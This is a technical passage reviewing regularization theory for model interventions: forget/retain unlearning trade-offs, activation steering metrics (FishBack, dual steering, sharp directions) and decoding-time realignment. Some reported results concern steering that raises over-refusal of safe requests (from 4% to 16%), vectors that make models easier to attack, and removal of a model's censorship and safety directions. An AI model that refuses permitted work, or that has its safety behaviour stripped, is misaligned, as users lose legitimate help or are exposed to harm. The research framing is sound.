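This assumes that C_r is invertible, so that the retain activations have some energy in every direction. We can then choose coordinates in which they have unit energy in every direction and C_r becomes the identity matrix. A rotation makes C_f diagonal as well, with entries γ₁, γ₂, … along the new axes, or modes. Each γ is the ratio of forget energy to retain energy in that mode. In these coordinates, the update removes the fraction

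γ/(γ + ρ)

of the layer's response to each mode. This is the Tikhonov filter factor with γ in place of σ² and ρ in place of λ. Some closed-form unlearning methods solve problems of this kind, and replacing C_r with the identity from the start gives a soft projection known as a conceptor.

If wⱼ is the length of the layer's response to a unit input along mode j, then

energy left on the forget set = Σⱼ wⱼ² γⱼ (ρ/(γⱼ + ρ))²

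collateral change on the retain set = Σⱼ wⱼ² (γⱼ/(γⱼ + ρ))²

In a three-mode example, the values of γ are 100, 1 and 0.01, and every wⱼ equals 1. The forget set starts with an energy of 101.01. The collateral change is largest, at 3, when the update removes all three modes completely.

| ρ | Fraction removed at γ = 100, 1, 0.01 | Forget energy left | Reduction | Collateral change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
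| 100 | 0.50, 0.0099, 0.0001 | 25.99 | 74.3% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.99, 0.50, 0.0099 | 0.27 | 99.73% | 1.23 |
| 0.01 | 0.9999, 0.99, 0.50 | 0.0026 | 99.997% | 2.23 |

### Why the last fraction is expensive

Lowering ρ from 100 to 1 removes 25.7 units of forget energy and adds 0.98 units of collateral change. Lowering it from 1 to 0.01 adds slightly more collateral change, 1.00 units, but removes only 0.27 units of forget energy. The second step therefore removes about 98 times less forget energy per unit of collateral change.

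At any point on the regularization path, ρ is the reduction in forget energy per unit of added collateral change. If the update slightly increases the fraction φ removed from one mode, the forget energy falls at the rate 2γ(1 − φ) and the collateral change rises at the rate 2φ. At φ = γ/(γ + ρ), the ratio of these rates is ρ, whatever the value of γ. A small increase in collateral change therefore reduces forget energy by 100 times that increase at ρ = 100, but by only a hundredth of it at ρ = 0.01. Suppression with little collateral change comes from modes that the forget set uses far more than the retain set does. Once those are nearly gone, further suppression has to come from modes that matter mostly to the retain set.

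Whether removing the last fraction of forget energy justifies the loss of selectivity depends on how the rest of the network uses that fraction. At ρ = 1, the layer has lost 99.73% of its forget energy but keeps 99% of its response to the weakest mode. If later layers can produce the unwanted behaviour from that mode alone, the behaviour may survive the edit. If they depend on the strongest mode, the behaviour might disappear well before the energy does.

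### Why overlap fixes the frontier

For a given amount of collateral change, no other update P to this layer leaves less forget energy than the one on the path above. Both terms of the objective are convex in P, so varying ρ traces the whole frontier of best trade-offs. Gradient descent on the same objective reaches the same points if run to convergence, but more slowly.

A different filter can leave more forget energy for the same collateral change. Truncation that removes the first mode completely and leaves the others alone causes a collateral change of 1 and leaves 1.01 units of forget energy. The optimal update with the same collateral change has ρ of about 3.1 and leaves 0.67 units. It does better because it removes about a quarter of the second mode and keeps a little of the first, where removing the last few percent would add a lot of collateral change for little reduction in forget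 energy.

The frontier depends only on the ratios γⱼ and the response lengths wⱼ. If the forget and retain activations had the same distribution apart from their overall size, all the γⱼ would be equal, and the update would have to suppress every mode by the same fraction. With three modes of equal weight, a 99.73% reduction in forget energy would then cause 2.70 units of collateral change out of 3, compared with 1.23 in the example. If the forget set used only directions that the retain set never used, suppression would cause no collateral change on the retain set.

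A better optimizer therefore can't overcome heavy overlap. The team could look for a layer where the two sets separate more clearly, or narrow the forget set to what it needs to remove. The frontier applies only to a fixed linear update of one layer, so the team could also use a different kind of intervention, such as one that acts only when a classifier flags the prompt.

The frontier's accuracy also depends on how well the retain set covers the behavior to be preserved. A mode that the retain examples don't use has a very large γ, so the formula assigns almost no loss to removing it, even if other users depend on it.

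### Spectral steering of diffusion generators

Diffusion models generate images, sound or movement by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. *Spectral Steering* (Moroncelli, Leanza and Roveda, 2026) applies the Tikhonov filter to these models without retraining them. The user chooses measurable properties of the output and writes a request d that lists the desired change in each one, with zero for any that should stay the same. An animator might ask for a character's wrist to move while its feet stay planted. The method then changes the partly denoised state so that the finished output meets the request.

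Here J is the Jacobian of the chosen properties with respect to that state, taken through all the remaining denoising steps. Ordinary gradient guidance pushes the state along Jᵀd. This is a single Landweber step, and it multiplies each component of the requested change d by a factor proportional to σ², the square of that component's singular value. Spectral steering uses (JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹Jᵀd, with λ set to 0.01 times the largest σ². A direction whose singular value is one-tenth of the largest gets a factor of 0.5, while gradient guidance would give it a hundredth of the factor it gives the strongest direction.

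Suppose a request has equal components in two directions with singular values 1 and 0.1. Gradient guidance delivers them in the ratio 100 to 1, and the cosine between the requested and delivered changes is about 0.71. The damped inverse delivers 0.99 and 0.5, for a cosine of about 0.95. If the request lay entirely in one of these directions, both methods would have a cosine of 1, however unequal the singular values. The benefit of the damped inverse therefore depends on both the singular values and how the request is spread over the singular directions.

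Moroncelli and colleagues use this to predict, before each edit, how much the damped inverse will improve the cosine. Across 8,923 edits to images, audio and robot movements, the predicted and actual improvements had a rank correlation of 0.79, compared with −0.11 for the condition number (the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value). These figures exclude three groups of tasks, with 1,439 edits, in which the linear approximation turned out to be poor. The researchers excluded them after seeing the results, so 0.79 is too optimistic for a user who doesn't know in advance whether the approximation will hold.

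Tests on character animation compared the filter with gradient guidance at the same predicted overall movement, which controls for the size of the push. When the request was to avoid an obstacle, unintended movement fell from 1.215 to 0.219 times the requested movement. When it was to reach with a wrist while keeping the feet still, the ratio fell from 1.477 to 0.507. Each ratio is an average over 50 random starting points. With only one property to control, the two methods should give identical results, and they did in all 935 pairs tested.

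A single correction improved selectivity but often fell short of the target. It brought the character within tolerance in 18% of the obstacle cases and 14% of the reaching cases. Recomputing J and correcting the remaining error three more times raised these figures to 98% and 96%. Repeating the correction compensates for both nonlinearity and the filter's bias.

Well-tuned general optimizers sometimes did as well or better. The standard optimizer L-BFGS was about as successful as the spectral method on both animation tasks. On a planning task with many obstacles, its average final error was 0.042, compared with 0.636 for four spectral corrections. Evidently, a filter that works well on the linear problem doesn't always give the best answer to the nonlinear one.

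The method also does not protect properties that the user leaves out. In simulations of a robot arm, dropping the requirement to avoid an obstacle reduced the error in reaching the target from 1.30 cm to 0.70 cm, but the share of runs without contact fell from 83.2% to 61.9%. The same problem would arise in a language model if a team listed formality and politeness as properties to preserve but forgot truthfulness. The team would also need differentiable measures of these traits, and the available classifiers are much noisier than measurements of a simulated arm.

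### Carrying a concept's effect between layers

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) uses the same filter inside language models, mainly to read concepts from activations. Its method, Concept Lens, looks for complete concepts such as "black hole", whereas existing methods can detect single tokens such as "black". It places a candidate concept in a fixed prompt, extracts a vector for it at one layer, and compares the vector's predicted effect with that of the activation being studied.

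The two activations may come from different layers, which represent the same concept differently. For each layer, the method uses an average Jacobian J that predicts how a change there affects the final layer. If v₁ is the concept's vector at the first layer, its effect is e = J₁v₁. The method then looks for a vector v at the second layer that has the same effect, by minimizing

‖J₂v − e‖² + λ‖v‖²

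The solution reproduces each component of e scaled by σ²/(σ² + λ), where σ is the corresponding singular value of J₂. Components that the second layer could reproduce only with a very long vector mostly disappear.

Gong and colleagues split the resulting error into the noise and bias terms of the classical theory. The noise term is the error in the original concept vector after it has passed through J₁ and the filter, and the bias term is the part of the true effect that the filter removes. Across five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, the transfer lost a median of 0.015% to 0.29% of the effect's energy at the layers tested. Such small losses would be expected if concepts act mainly through strong directions, but a very small λ would also produce them, whichever directions the concepts used.

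The later comparison ignores the length of the transferred effect, so a filter can change which concept ranks highest only by shrinking components unevenly, which changes the effect's direction. Similarly, in spectral steering, a larger coefficient can offset uniform shrinkage but cannot restore the proportions of a request after uneven shrinkage. In the forget and retain problem, however, uneven suppression makes the update selective, because the update should act most strongly on the modes that the forget set uses most. Uneven filter factors can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the request already specifies what to preserve.

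On 2,400 prompts that hinted at an unstated concept, Concept Lens ranked the right concept in its top ten 36.6% or 54.5% of the time on average, depending on the token-level method it built on. Template Lens, which uses a fixed list of concepts, did so 21.7% of the time. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the method never proposed the right concept. Adding it to the list of candidates raised the success rate to between 80.2% and 98.8%.

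They also tested whether the vectors could change the model's answers. For each prompt, they removed the vector for the concept it implied and added the vector for another concept. The answer associated with the new concept entered the model's top ten in 27.6% to 60.9% of trials, depending on the model and version of the method. Removing the original vector without adding another is closer to a safety intervention that suppresses a behaviour. This only partly suppressed the original answer, which stayed in the top ten in 30% to 43% of trials, compared with at least 89.6% when they added a random vector of matching size. These tests cover the whole method, so they don't isolate the filter's contribution, and the answer rankings measure strength but not side effects on unrelated prompts.

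## In what units should the side effects of an intervention be measured?

Tikhonov regularization penalizes an intervention by its length, but the side effects can also depend on its direction. A push in one direction may leave a model's answers unchanged, while a push of the same length in another direction makes them nonsensical. A safety team therefore needs a penalty that weights directions differently.

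### General-form regularization

General-form Tikhonov regularization minimizes

‖Jv − b‖² + λ‖Lv‖²

where the matrix L sets how much each direction counts. In imaging, L often takes differences between neighbouring pixels, so that rough pictures cost more than smooth ones. *Regularized Linear Inversion with Randomized Singular Value Decomposition* (2019) gives the solution as (JᵀJ + λLᵀL)⁻¹Jᵀb in the notation used here. According to *Estimation of the Regularization Parameter in Linear Discrete Ill-Posed Problems* (2016), J and L must have no null-space direction in common, since neither term would then control a push along it.

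If J stretches a direction by σ and L stretches it by μ, the filter factor becomes σ²/(σ² + λμ²). Suppose λ = 0.01 and the model responds equally to two directions, with σ = 1 for both. If the team decides that a push in the second direction counts as ten times larger, with μ = 1 for the first and μ = 10 for the second, the filter factors are 0.99 and 0.5. The forget-and-retain update in the previous section was also a general-form problem, with changes on the retain set as the penalty.

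The penalty matters most when the team wants to change a single score, such as the log-odds of refusal. Let δ be the change to the activation, q the gradient of the score, and ρ the change in score the team wants. The score then changes by about qᵀδ. Minimizing (qᵀδ − ρ)² + λδᵀMδ, with M = LᵀL, gives a δ proportional to M⁻¹q for any value of the regularization parameter λ, so M determines the direction of the change and λ affects only its size. M is called a metric because δᵀMδ takes the place of squared length.

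The theory doesn't supply M. *Optimal Regularization Parameters for General-Form Tikhonov Regularization* (2014) describes how researchers came to combine several penalties because L was hard to choose.

### Protecting named directions

One option is to list the directions that the intervention should leave alone. Let these be the columns of a matrix A. Ridge residualization fits the steering vector v as a combination of these columns by ridge regression, then subtracts the fit:

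v − A(AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀv = (I + AAᵀ/λ)⁻¹v

The equality is a standard matrix identity. Its right-hand side has the form M⁻¹v, so the subtraction amounts to steering under the metric I + AAᵀ/λ. A step δ then costs

‖δ‖² + ‖Aᵀδ‖²/λ

which is its squared length plus its squared overlaps with the protected directions, divided by λ. With one protected direction of unit length and λ = 0.01, a push along that direction costs 101 times as much as an equal push elsewhere. The procedure keeps about 1% of v's component along it.

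*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) used this method to study political censorship in language models. Before removing a direction associated with politically sensitive topics, Frank protected mathematics, coding, reasoning, writing and safety. Each capability contributed two columns, the mean activation over eight prompts and the direction in which those activations varied most. Overlap with the protected capabilities fell from about 7% to about 0%.

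The method penalizes overlap directly, so this drop doesn't show that the capabilities were preserved. Eight prompts may also be too few to locate a capability. When Frank estimated a safety direction from 8 pairs of prompts and again from 120, the two estimates had a cosine similarity of only 0.19 to 0.44.

A fixed list may also miss directions that matter for a particular steering vector. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) examines the component of each steering vector that makes a model easier to attack. Across three models, the cosine similarities between the components for different behaviours ranged from 0.24 to 0.84. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the average of the components for three behaviours from a sycophancy vector did not fully restore safety. Correcting the sycophancy vector individually did restore it, and brought the average attack success rate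 below the baseline.

### Weighting directions by ordinary activations

Instead of drawing up a list, a team can penalize changes more in directions that ordinary activations use heavily. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines the damage from moving an activation h to x as (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h). In principle, Σ is a weighted average over all meaningful features, and a team could set the weights to penalize disturbing truthfulness especially heavily. Since nobody can list every feature, the paper instead uses the average of hhᵀ over a sample of text. The ridge direction of García-Ferrero and colleagues uses a similar metric. Nguyen and colleagues' method, COAST, finds the activation with the least damage among those that have the same length as h and a chosen cosine with the target direction.

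On Qwen2.5-14B, this measure of damage correlated with accuracy more strongly than −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. But the data points came from steering at different strengths. Stronger steering increases almost any measure of size and also lowers accuracy, so ordinary length might have correlated just as well.

A comparison with Slerp, which solves the same problem using ordinary length, is more informative. The choice of metric made little difference to benchmark accuracy here. Averaged over steering strengths, the two methods differed by at most 0.33 percentage points in each of four models, and Slerp was slightly ahead in two.

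Measures based on activations can also miss interactions in later layers. In Qwen3-8B, Frank's political and safety directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.05, yet removing the safety direction also removed political censorship. A team that changed one direction while protecting the other would have seen almost no overlap, and so would have had little reason to expect this side effect.

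### Measuring changes in the output

A more direct measure is how far an intervention moves the model's next-token probabilities, expressed as a KL divergence. If p lists the current probabilities and the logits change by a small amount Δz, the divergence is approximately

½ ΔzᵀHΔz, where H = diag(p) − ppᵀ

H is the Fisher information matrix of the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and a push widens the gap between their logits by 0.1. The divergence is about 0.00125 if the tokens are equally likely, but about 0.00005 if one already has a probability of 99%. The same change in logits therefore produces a divergence about 25 times smaller when the model is nearly certain.

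In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) applied this idea at the last layer, where a fixed set of token vectors converts the activation into logits. To steer a concept such as whether the next word is male or female, the usual method adds a linear probe's direction β to the activation. Park and colleagues object that β measures how a change affects the concept, so it is not necessarily the right change to apply.

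Their alternative, dual steering, represents an activation by its dual coordinates, the probability-weighted average of the token vectors, and adds a multiple of β to them. In ordinary coordinates, a small dual step points along C⁻¹β, where C is the covariance of the token vectors under the current probabilities. This is again the general formula M⁻¹q.

Park and colleagues prove that, among activations with a given probe score, the best dual-steered one gives the prediction with the smallest KL divergence from the original. It also disturbs unrelated predictions least if the odds between the two words are the same for every pair that differs only in the concept, such as "father" and "mother". The divergence then splits into a part due to the concept, which the probe score fixes, and a part due to everything else. The proof also assumes that the probe score fully determines the concept's probability,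 which may not be true of real probes.

In one test, Gemma-3-4B was steered from base verbs such as "maintain" to third-person forms such as "maintains". Ordinary steering moved probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way, while dual steering moved it directly between the verb forms. Dual steering generally preserved unrelated predictions better across tests on language and images. For some concepts, ordinary steering along a difference of mean activations also kept the divergence low, but it could still change the ranking of unrelated outputs.

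The covariance C is often close to singular. If "father" and "uncle" are the only likely words, C contains no variation between "father" and "mother", so C⁻¹β may not exist. Park and colleagues therefore use Tikhonov regularization, replacing C with C + λI.

### The pullback Fisher metric

Most steering takes place at earlier layers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, carry the output measure back to those layers through the Jacobian. Since Δz ≈ Jδ, the KL divergence caused by a small change δ is about ½δᵀGδ, where

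G = JᵀHJ

They call G the pullback Fisher metric. At the last layer, G reduces to the covariance C used in dual steering.

FishBack minimizes ½δᵀGδ while requiring a fixed change in the target concept, qᵀδ = ρ. At the minimum, the gradient of the cost must be parallel to the gradient of the constraint, so Gδ = νq for some number ν. If G is invertible, δ = νG⁻¹q, and the constraint fixes ν:

δ = ρG⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q)

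For example, let G = diag(100, 1), q = (1, 1) and ρ = 1. Both directions raise the concept score equally, but a unit step along the first causes 100 times as much output change. The plain step along q is (0.5, 0.5), and it causes an output change of ½(100 × 0.25 + 0.25), or about 12.6. The optimal step is about (0.0099, 0.990), and it causes an output change of 0.495.

The 25.5-fold reduction in side effects is the largest possible for this G. If the eigenvalues of G lie between a and b, the plain step has at most (a + b)²/(4ab) times the side effects of the optimal one. The actual reduction depends on how q is spread over the eigenvectors of G. With q = (1, 0), the two steps would be identical.

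The formula gives more weight to directions that hardly affect the output, which can make the step dangerously long. Suppose a third direction has an eigenvalue of 0.00001, and q has a component of 0.001 along it, perhaps because of estimation error. The table compares the exact solution with steps computed from G + λI.

| λ | Step | Length | Predicted KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.009, 0.901, 90.1) | 90.1 | 0.450 |
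| 1 | (0.019, 0.981, 0.002) | 0.98 | 0.500 |
| Very large | (0.5, 0.5, 0.0005) | 0.71 | 12.6 |

Without the Tikhonov term, the step is about 90 times longer and reduces the predicted divergence by only a tenth. The quadratic approximation is unlikely to hold over that distance. With λ = 1, the median eigenvalue, the step avoids the third direction and keeps nearly all of the reduction. FishBack also sets λ to the median positive eigenvalue. In GPT-2 Small, the largest eigenvalue of G was typically at least 49 million times the smallest, so a term like this is essential.

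Wang and colleagues adjusted this regularized direction before applying it, fixing its cosine with q at 0.3 for GPT-2 Small and 0.5 for the two larger models, because a direction with too small a component along q needs impractically long steps. But the computed directions in the larger models already had median cosines of about 0.7 to 0.9, so the adjustment typically lowered them. In the two-direction example, lowering the cosine from 0.71 to 0.5 raises the cost from 0.495 to 7.6, so the experiments may understate what the optimal direction could do.

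### How well FishBack preserved other predictions

Wang and colleagues tested three changes of verb form, from "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". They steered each context until the new form had 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the two forms' combined probability. At each target, they compared methods by the KL divergence among tokens outside the verb pairs.

On GPT-2 Small, FishBack caused less of this off-target divergence than five other steering methods, by median factors of 1.4 to 6.5. At the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the factors were 1.8 to 3.6. Much of this reduction may come from a better concept direction or from recomputing the step along the way. Comparing FishBack with a version that steered along q under ordinary length isolates the effect of the metric. FishBack's divergence was lower than that version's by median factors of 1.30 on GPT-2 Small, 1.79 on Llama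 and 2.45 on Qwen.

Carrying the metric back through J also reduced off-target divergence on GPT-2 Small and Qwen. Using the last layer's metric unchanged at earlier layers produced 1.35 to 3.56 times as much divergence. The results for Llama were inconclusive.

All these comparisons exclude cases where either method missed the target. This exclusion matters most for ActAdd, the method with the 6.5-fold difference, which reached only 12.7% of targets at GPT-2 Small's earliest tested layer. FishBack reached 68% to 75% of targets on Qwen.

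The advantage mostly disappeared at the deepest layers tested in the larger models, where only 1 of 18 comparisons was statistically significant on Llama and 2 of 18 on Qwen. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to G becoming more uniform, which limits the possible saving. That explanation doesn't fit Llama well. The ratio of the largest to smallest measured eigenvalue was about 4,000 at layer 16, where 10 of 18 comparisons were significant, and 3,900 at layer 24, where only one was. Even a ratio of 3,900 would allow a nearly thousandfold saving. The concept's orientation relative to the strong directions of G predicted the remaining gains better, with rank correlations of 0.50 on Llama and 0.62 on Qwen.

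It is unclear how far these results apply to safety behaviours. Verb forms have clear word pairs and show up in the next token, while flattery or deception may develop over several paragraphs. KL divergence also does not account for meaning. Moving 10% of the probability from "large" to "big" can count as much as moving it from "safe" to "unsafe". A team that cares more about some errors than others therefore has to add its own weights.

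### The steering Hessian

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, reached a related metric by studying why steering vectors are unreliable. They chose a first token that signals the wanted behaviour, such as the "I" that begins "I can't help with that". The steering Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of that token's negative log-probability with respect to the steering vector, averaged over prompts. One part of it is FishBack's G, evaluated at the steered activations, averaged over prompts and multiplied by the square of the steering strength. The other part comes from the curvature of the later layers.

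Azizi and colleagues call the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues sharp directions. They estimated 15 sharp directions from 12 prompts and subtracted the steering vector's components along them. These components made up only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, so the cleaned vector's cosine similarity with the original stayed above 0.974.

They also report that this cut curvature by a median factor of 4. That factor is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the sixteenth largest, so it measures the drop in worst-case curvature over all possible vectors. The curvature along the actual steering vector may have fallen by more or less.

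Cleaning improved the generated text in all 25 conditions tested. On Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the unsteered model refused 78% of harmful requests. The original vector, which was meant to increase refusal, lowered this to between 36% and 44%, while the cleaned vector raised it to between 88% and 98%. Cleaning also reduced, but did not remove, the side effect of refusing safe requests. In a separate test at lower strength, the model refused 4% of safe requests without steering, 16% with the original vector and 11% with the cleaned one.

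### Do sharp directions oppose the intended behaviour?

The benefit of cleaning fits FishBack's theory. In the earlier two-direction example, removing the sharp direction from (0.5, 0.5) leaves (0, 0.5). Doubling this to restore the wanted concept change gives (0, 1), which has a side effect of 0.5, close to the optimal 0.495. Cleaning acts as a crude version of FishBack that completely removes the sharp directions instead of shrinking them.

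Azizi and colleagues go further and argue that sharp directions reverse the intended behaviour. When they steered with the sharp component alone, the unwanted token was more likely than the wanted one on 53% to 100% of prompts, depending on the condition. But random directions gave rates of 60% to 86% in most conditions. As defined, the measure doesn't account for how likely each token was before steering, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that steering caused the reversal. They also rescaled the sharp component to the full length of the vector before testing it, which makes a component with 5% of the squared length about 4.5 times as strong.

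Curvature alone can't explain a reversal, because it is the same for a push δ and its opposite, −δ. In the two-direction example, the sharp direction raises the concept score as much as the other one does, and FishBack still pushes slightly along it. A real reversal could happen because the original vector, computed from only 20 pairs of prompts, points the wrong way along the sharp directions, or because the pushes are too large for the quadratic approximation. Both explanations are compatible with FishBack, which takes the sign of each push from q and approaches the target in small steps.

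Removing too many directions can also discard useful control. On sycophancy in Llama, cleaning worked best with 5 directions removed and less well with 25.

Azizi and colleagues also compared the sharp directions with the 15 directions in which Qwen's activations varied most on ordinary text. In the one setting they tested, the two sets were about as unrelated as random ones, with a mean cosine of 0.077. Removing the high-variance directions instead of the sharp ones made steering worse. A team that uses activation variance to decide what to protect may therefore fail to protect the directions that affect the output most.

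## What happens as an intervention is made stronger?

As the regularization parameter falls from a very large value towards zero, the solution follows a regularization path from no intervention to the unregularized solution. For several penalties, the theory describes the whole path, which has no jumps. Measured responses to steering are often less orderly, although some of their odd shapes are compatible with a smooth path.

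### Stopping gradient descent early

A team can keep an intervention weak by training it only briefly, as when Landweber iteration stops early. As the steps become very small, that method approaches gradient flow, in which x starts at zero and changes at the rate Aᵀ(b − Ax). Its filter factor after time t is

1 − exp(−tσ²)

Ridge (Tikhonov) regression at λ = 1/t is the natural comparison for gradient flow run for time t. Where tσ² = 1, ridge produces 0.5 of the requested change and gradient flow produces 0.632. Where tσ² = 0.1, the fractions are almost equal, at 0.091 and 0.095.

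Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, proved that the expected squared error of gradient flow at time t is at most 1.69 times that of ridge at λ = 1/t, for every t. The proof compares bias and variance in each principal direction. Gradient flow delivers at least as much of the request as ridge does, so its bias is no larger. Its filter factor is at most 1.2985 times ridge's, so its variance is at most 1.2985², or about 1.69, times as large.

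The bound limits how much worse gradient flow can be than ridge, but not the reverse. With very little noise, ridge can be far worse because of the saturation effect described earlier. Where tσ² = 10, ridge leaves 9% of the request undelivered and gradient flow leaves about 0.005%. In simulations with 500 samples and 1,000 features, the error of gradient flow never exceeded 1.22 times that of ridge. When Ali and colleagues compared solutions of equal length instead of matching t to 1/λ, the ratio never exceeded 1.005.

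The theorem holds for any matrix A, but it assumes the data are a linear function of the true solution plus noise. The noise must have mean zero, have the same variance in every measurement, and be uncorrelated between measurements. The bound applies to errors in the solution and to errors in its predictions on the sampled inputs. For new inputs, which matter most to a safety team, the proof covers only the average over many possible true solutions with no preferred direction.

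Fine-tuning a network breaks the linearity assumption because the network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so the matrix that plays the role of A changes during training. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (Paik, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the assumption to any smooth convex loss, which would cover training a linear probe. It shows that after T steps of size η, with λ = 1/(ηT), the loss plus λ/4 times the squared distance from the starting weights is no greater than the lowest value any weights could give for the loss plus λ times that squared distance. The proof requires a convex loss, and a network's loss generally is not convex. Early stopping may still act as regularization in a network, but neither result guarantees it.

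### Sparse penalties

A sparse penalty sums the absolute values of the components of x instead of their squares. For a single component, minimizing ½(x − z)² + τ|x|, where τ is the regularization parameter, gives the soft-threshold rule. This rule moves z towards zero by τ, or sets it to zero if the move would cross zero.

Suppose the unregularized solution is (3, 1, −0.4) and the components do not interact.

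| τ | Sparse solution |
|---|---|
| 4 | (0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 0.5 | (2.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 0.1 | (2.9, 0.9, −0.3) |

The components enter one at a time, when τ falls below 3, 1 and 0.4. Each grows from zero, so the path is continuous but bends at these points. Ridge would include all three components at every finite λ. The sparse penalty also shrinks the components it keeps, and statisticians sometimes correct for this by refitting those components without the penalty.

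*End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses such a penalty in a steering method called LinEAS. LinEAS multiplies each activation by a learned factor and adds a learned offset. Training adjusts the factors and offsets across all the chosen layers together, so that activations on toxic sentences resemble those on harmless ones. The penalty pulls the factors towards 1 and the offsets towards 0, the values that leave an activation unchanged. A second penalty can switch off whole layers, and the coefficient γ scales both penalties.

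On Qwen-7B, with 32 sentences of each kind and no sparsity, LinEAS cut the share of toxic responses from 25.2% to 15.4% on the harder of two tests. Raising γ reduced the number of altered activations to roughly 1,000 out of 100,000, while toxicity stayed about as low. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, improved slightly, as did the model's ability to predict ordinary text. There was little lost accuracy to recover, however, since LinEAS without sparsity had lowered MMLU accuracy by only 0.7 points. Refitting the remaining components did not improve the results.

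The length of training also mattered. Training for 100 steps barely reduced toxicity, 1,000 steps worked well, and 10,000 steps gradually damaged general ability. We would expect this pattern from early stopping, even though this training problem isn't convex. Because it isn't convex, activations won't necessarily enter in the orderly sequence of the example above.

### KL penalties

Alignment training often raises a reward r, which scores responses, while a KL penalty keeps the model close to a reference model. Let p₀(y) be the reference model's probability of response y to some prompt. Training looks for the distribution p that maximizes

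average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

where β is the regularization parameter. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't help, so r(y) − β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) must be the same for every response. The solution, p₁, is therefore proportional to p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Finding the best β would normally require training a model for each value. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, showed how to avoid this. Replacing β with β/λ changes the exponent to λr(y)/β. Since exp(r(y)/β) is proportional to p₁(y)/p₀(y), the new solution is

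p_λ(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1−λ) p₁(y)^λ

The reference model and one aligned model thus determine the entire path. Here λ is a mixing weight, so a larger λ means weaker regularization, the reverse of its role in ridge. For any two responses a and b,

log[p_λ(a)/p_λ(b)] = (1 − λ) log[p₀(a)/p₀(b)] + λ log[p₁(a)/p₁(b)]

The log-odds move in a straight line as λ increases.

Suppose a model has two possible responses, and alignment lowers the probability of the unwanted one from 0.5 to 0.1. Its odds fall from 1 to 1/9, so at any λ they are 9^(−λ). At λ = 0.5 the odds are 1/3 and the probability is 0.25. At λ = 2 the odds are 1/81 and the probability is about 0.012.

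Log-odds change linearly with λ for individual responses, but not always for groups. Suppose the 0.5 consists of two unwanted responses at 0.25 each, and alignment lowers one to 0.09 and the other to 0.01. Their combined probability at λ = 2 is about 0.020 instead of 0.012, because nearly all of it comes from the response that alignment suppressed less.

Paik and colleagues note that early stopping produces exactly the same path as KL regularization when exponentiated gradient descent is run on a linear loss. Exponentiated gradient descent multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor that depends on that outcome's loss, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After T steps of size η, the factors combine into a single exponential, with 1/(ηT) in place of the KL penalty weight β.

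### From whole responses to tokens

The formula for p_λ is exact for whole responses if training has found the true optimum. Using it directly would require a sum over every possible response, so Liu and colleagues apply it one token at a time. At each position they add λ times the aligned model's logits to (1 − λ) times the reference model's logits, and sample from the result.

This is an approximation because the exact probability of an opening word also depends on what can follow it. Suppose both models open with "Sure" half the time and "Sorry" the other half. After "Sure", the reference model gives unwanted content half the time and the aligned model 10% of the time. After "Sorry", the models behave identically. At λ = 2, the token-by-token method still opens with "Sure" half the time, and the overall probability of unwanted content is 0.61%. The exact formula opens with "Sure" 62% of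 the time, because the aligned model is much more likely than the reference model to follow it with acceptable content, and the overall probability of unwanted content is 0.76%.

In experiments on summarization, dialogue and reducing false statements, the approximation behaved much like models retrained at the corresponding β. It doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. In one example, Liu and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter model how to make a fake credit card. The model gave instructions at λ = 0 and a warning at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it still warned the user, but words ran together and the text began to lose coherence.

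In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) measured side effects along a similar path. They trained one extra layer near a model's input and mixed the logits computed with and without it. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on tests of response quality (Arena-Hard), school mathematics (GSM8K), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and the second turn of a conversation (MT-Bench, scored out of 10).

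| λ | Arena-Hard win rate | GSM8K accuracy | TruthfulQA | Second-turn score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 82.2% | 56.4% | 7.01 |
| 0.5 | 30.5% | 77.8% | 57.3% | 7.53 |
| 1 | 45.1% | 72.7% | 58.4% | 6.70 |
| 1.5 | 50.8% | 69.0% | 59.6% | 5.94 |
| 2 | 50.3% | 65.5% | 61.1% | 5.58 |

Going from λ = 0 to 1 raised the Arena-Hard score by 36.8 points and lowered the mathematics score by 9.5. Going from 1 to 2 raised Arena-Hard by only 5.2 more and lowered mathematics by another 7.2. This resembles the forget-and-retain frontier, where the last part of the change also had the worst trade-off. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, as its mathematics accuracy rose from 57.0% to 60.7% at λ = 1 before falling to 54.7% at λ = 2.

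### Realigning diffusion models

*DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) extended realignment to diffusion models. Computing the exact mixture for a finished image would require summing over all the partly denoised images that could lead to it, so the method instead mixes the two models' predictions at each denoising step. Each prediction is a Gaussian, and mixing two Gaussians in this way gives another Gaussian. If the two have equal variance, the mixture keeps that variance and its mean is (1 − λ)μ₀ + λμ₁.

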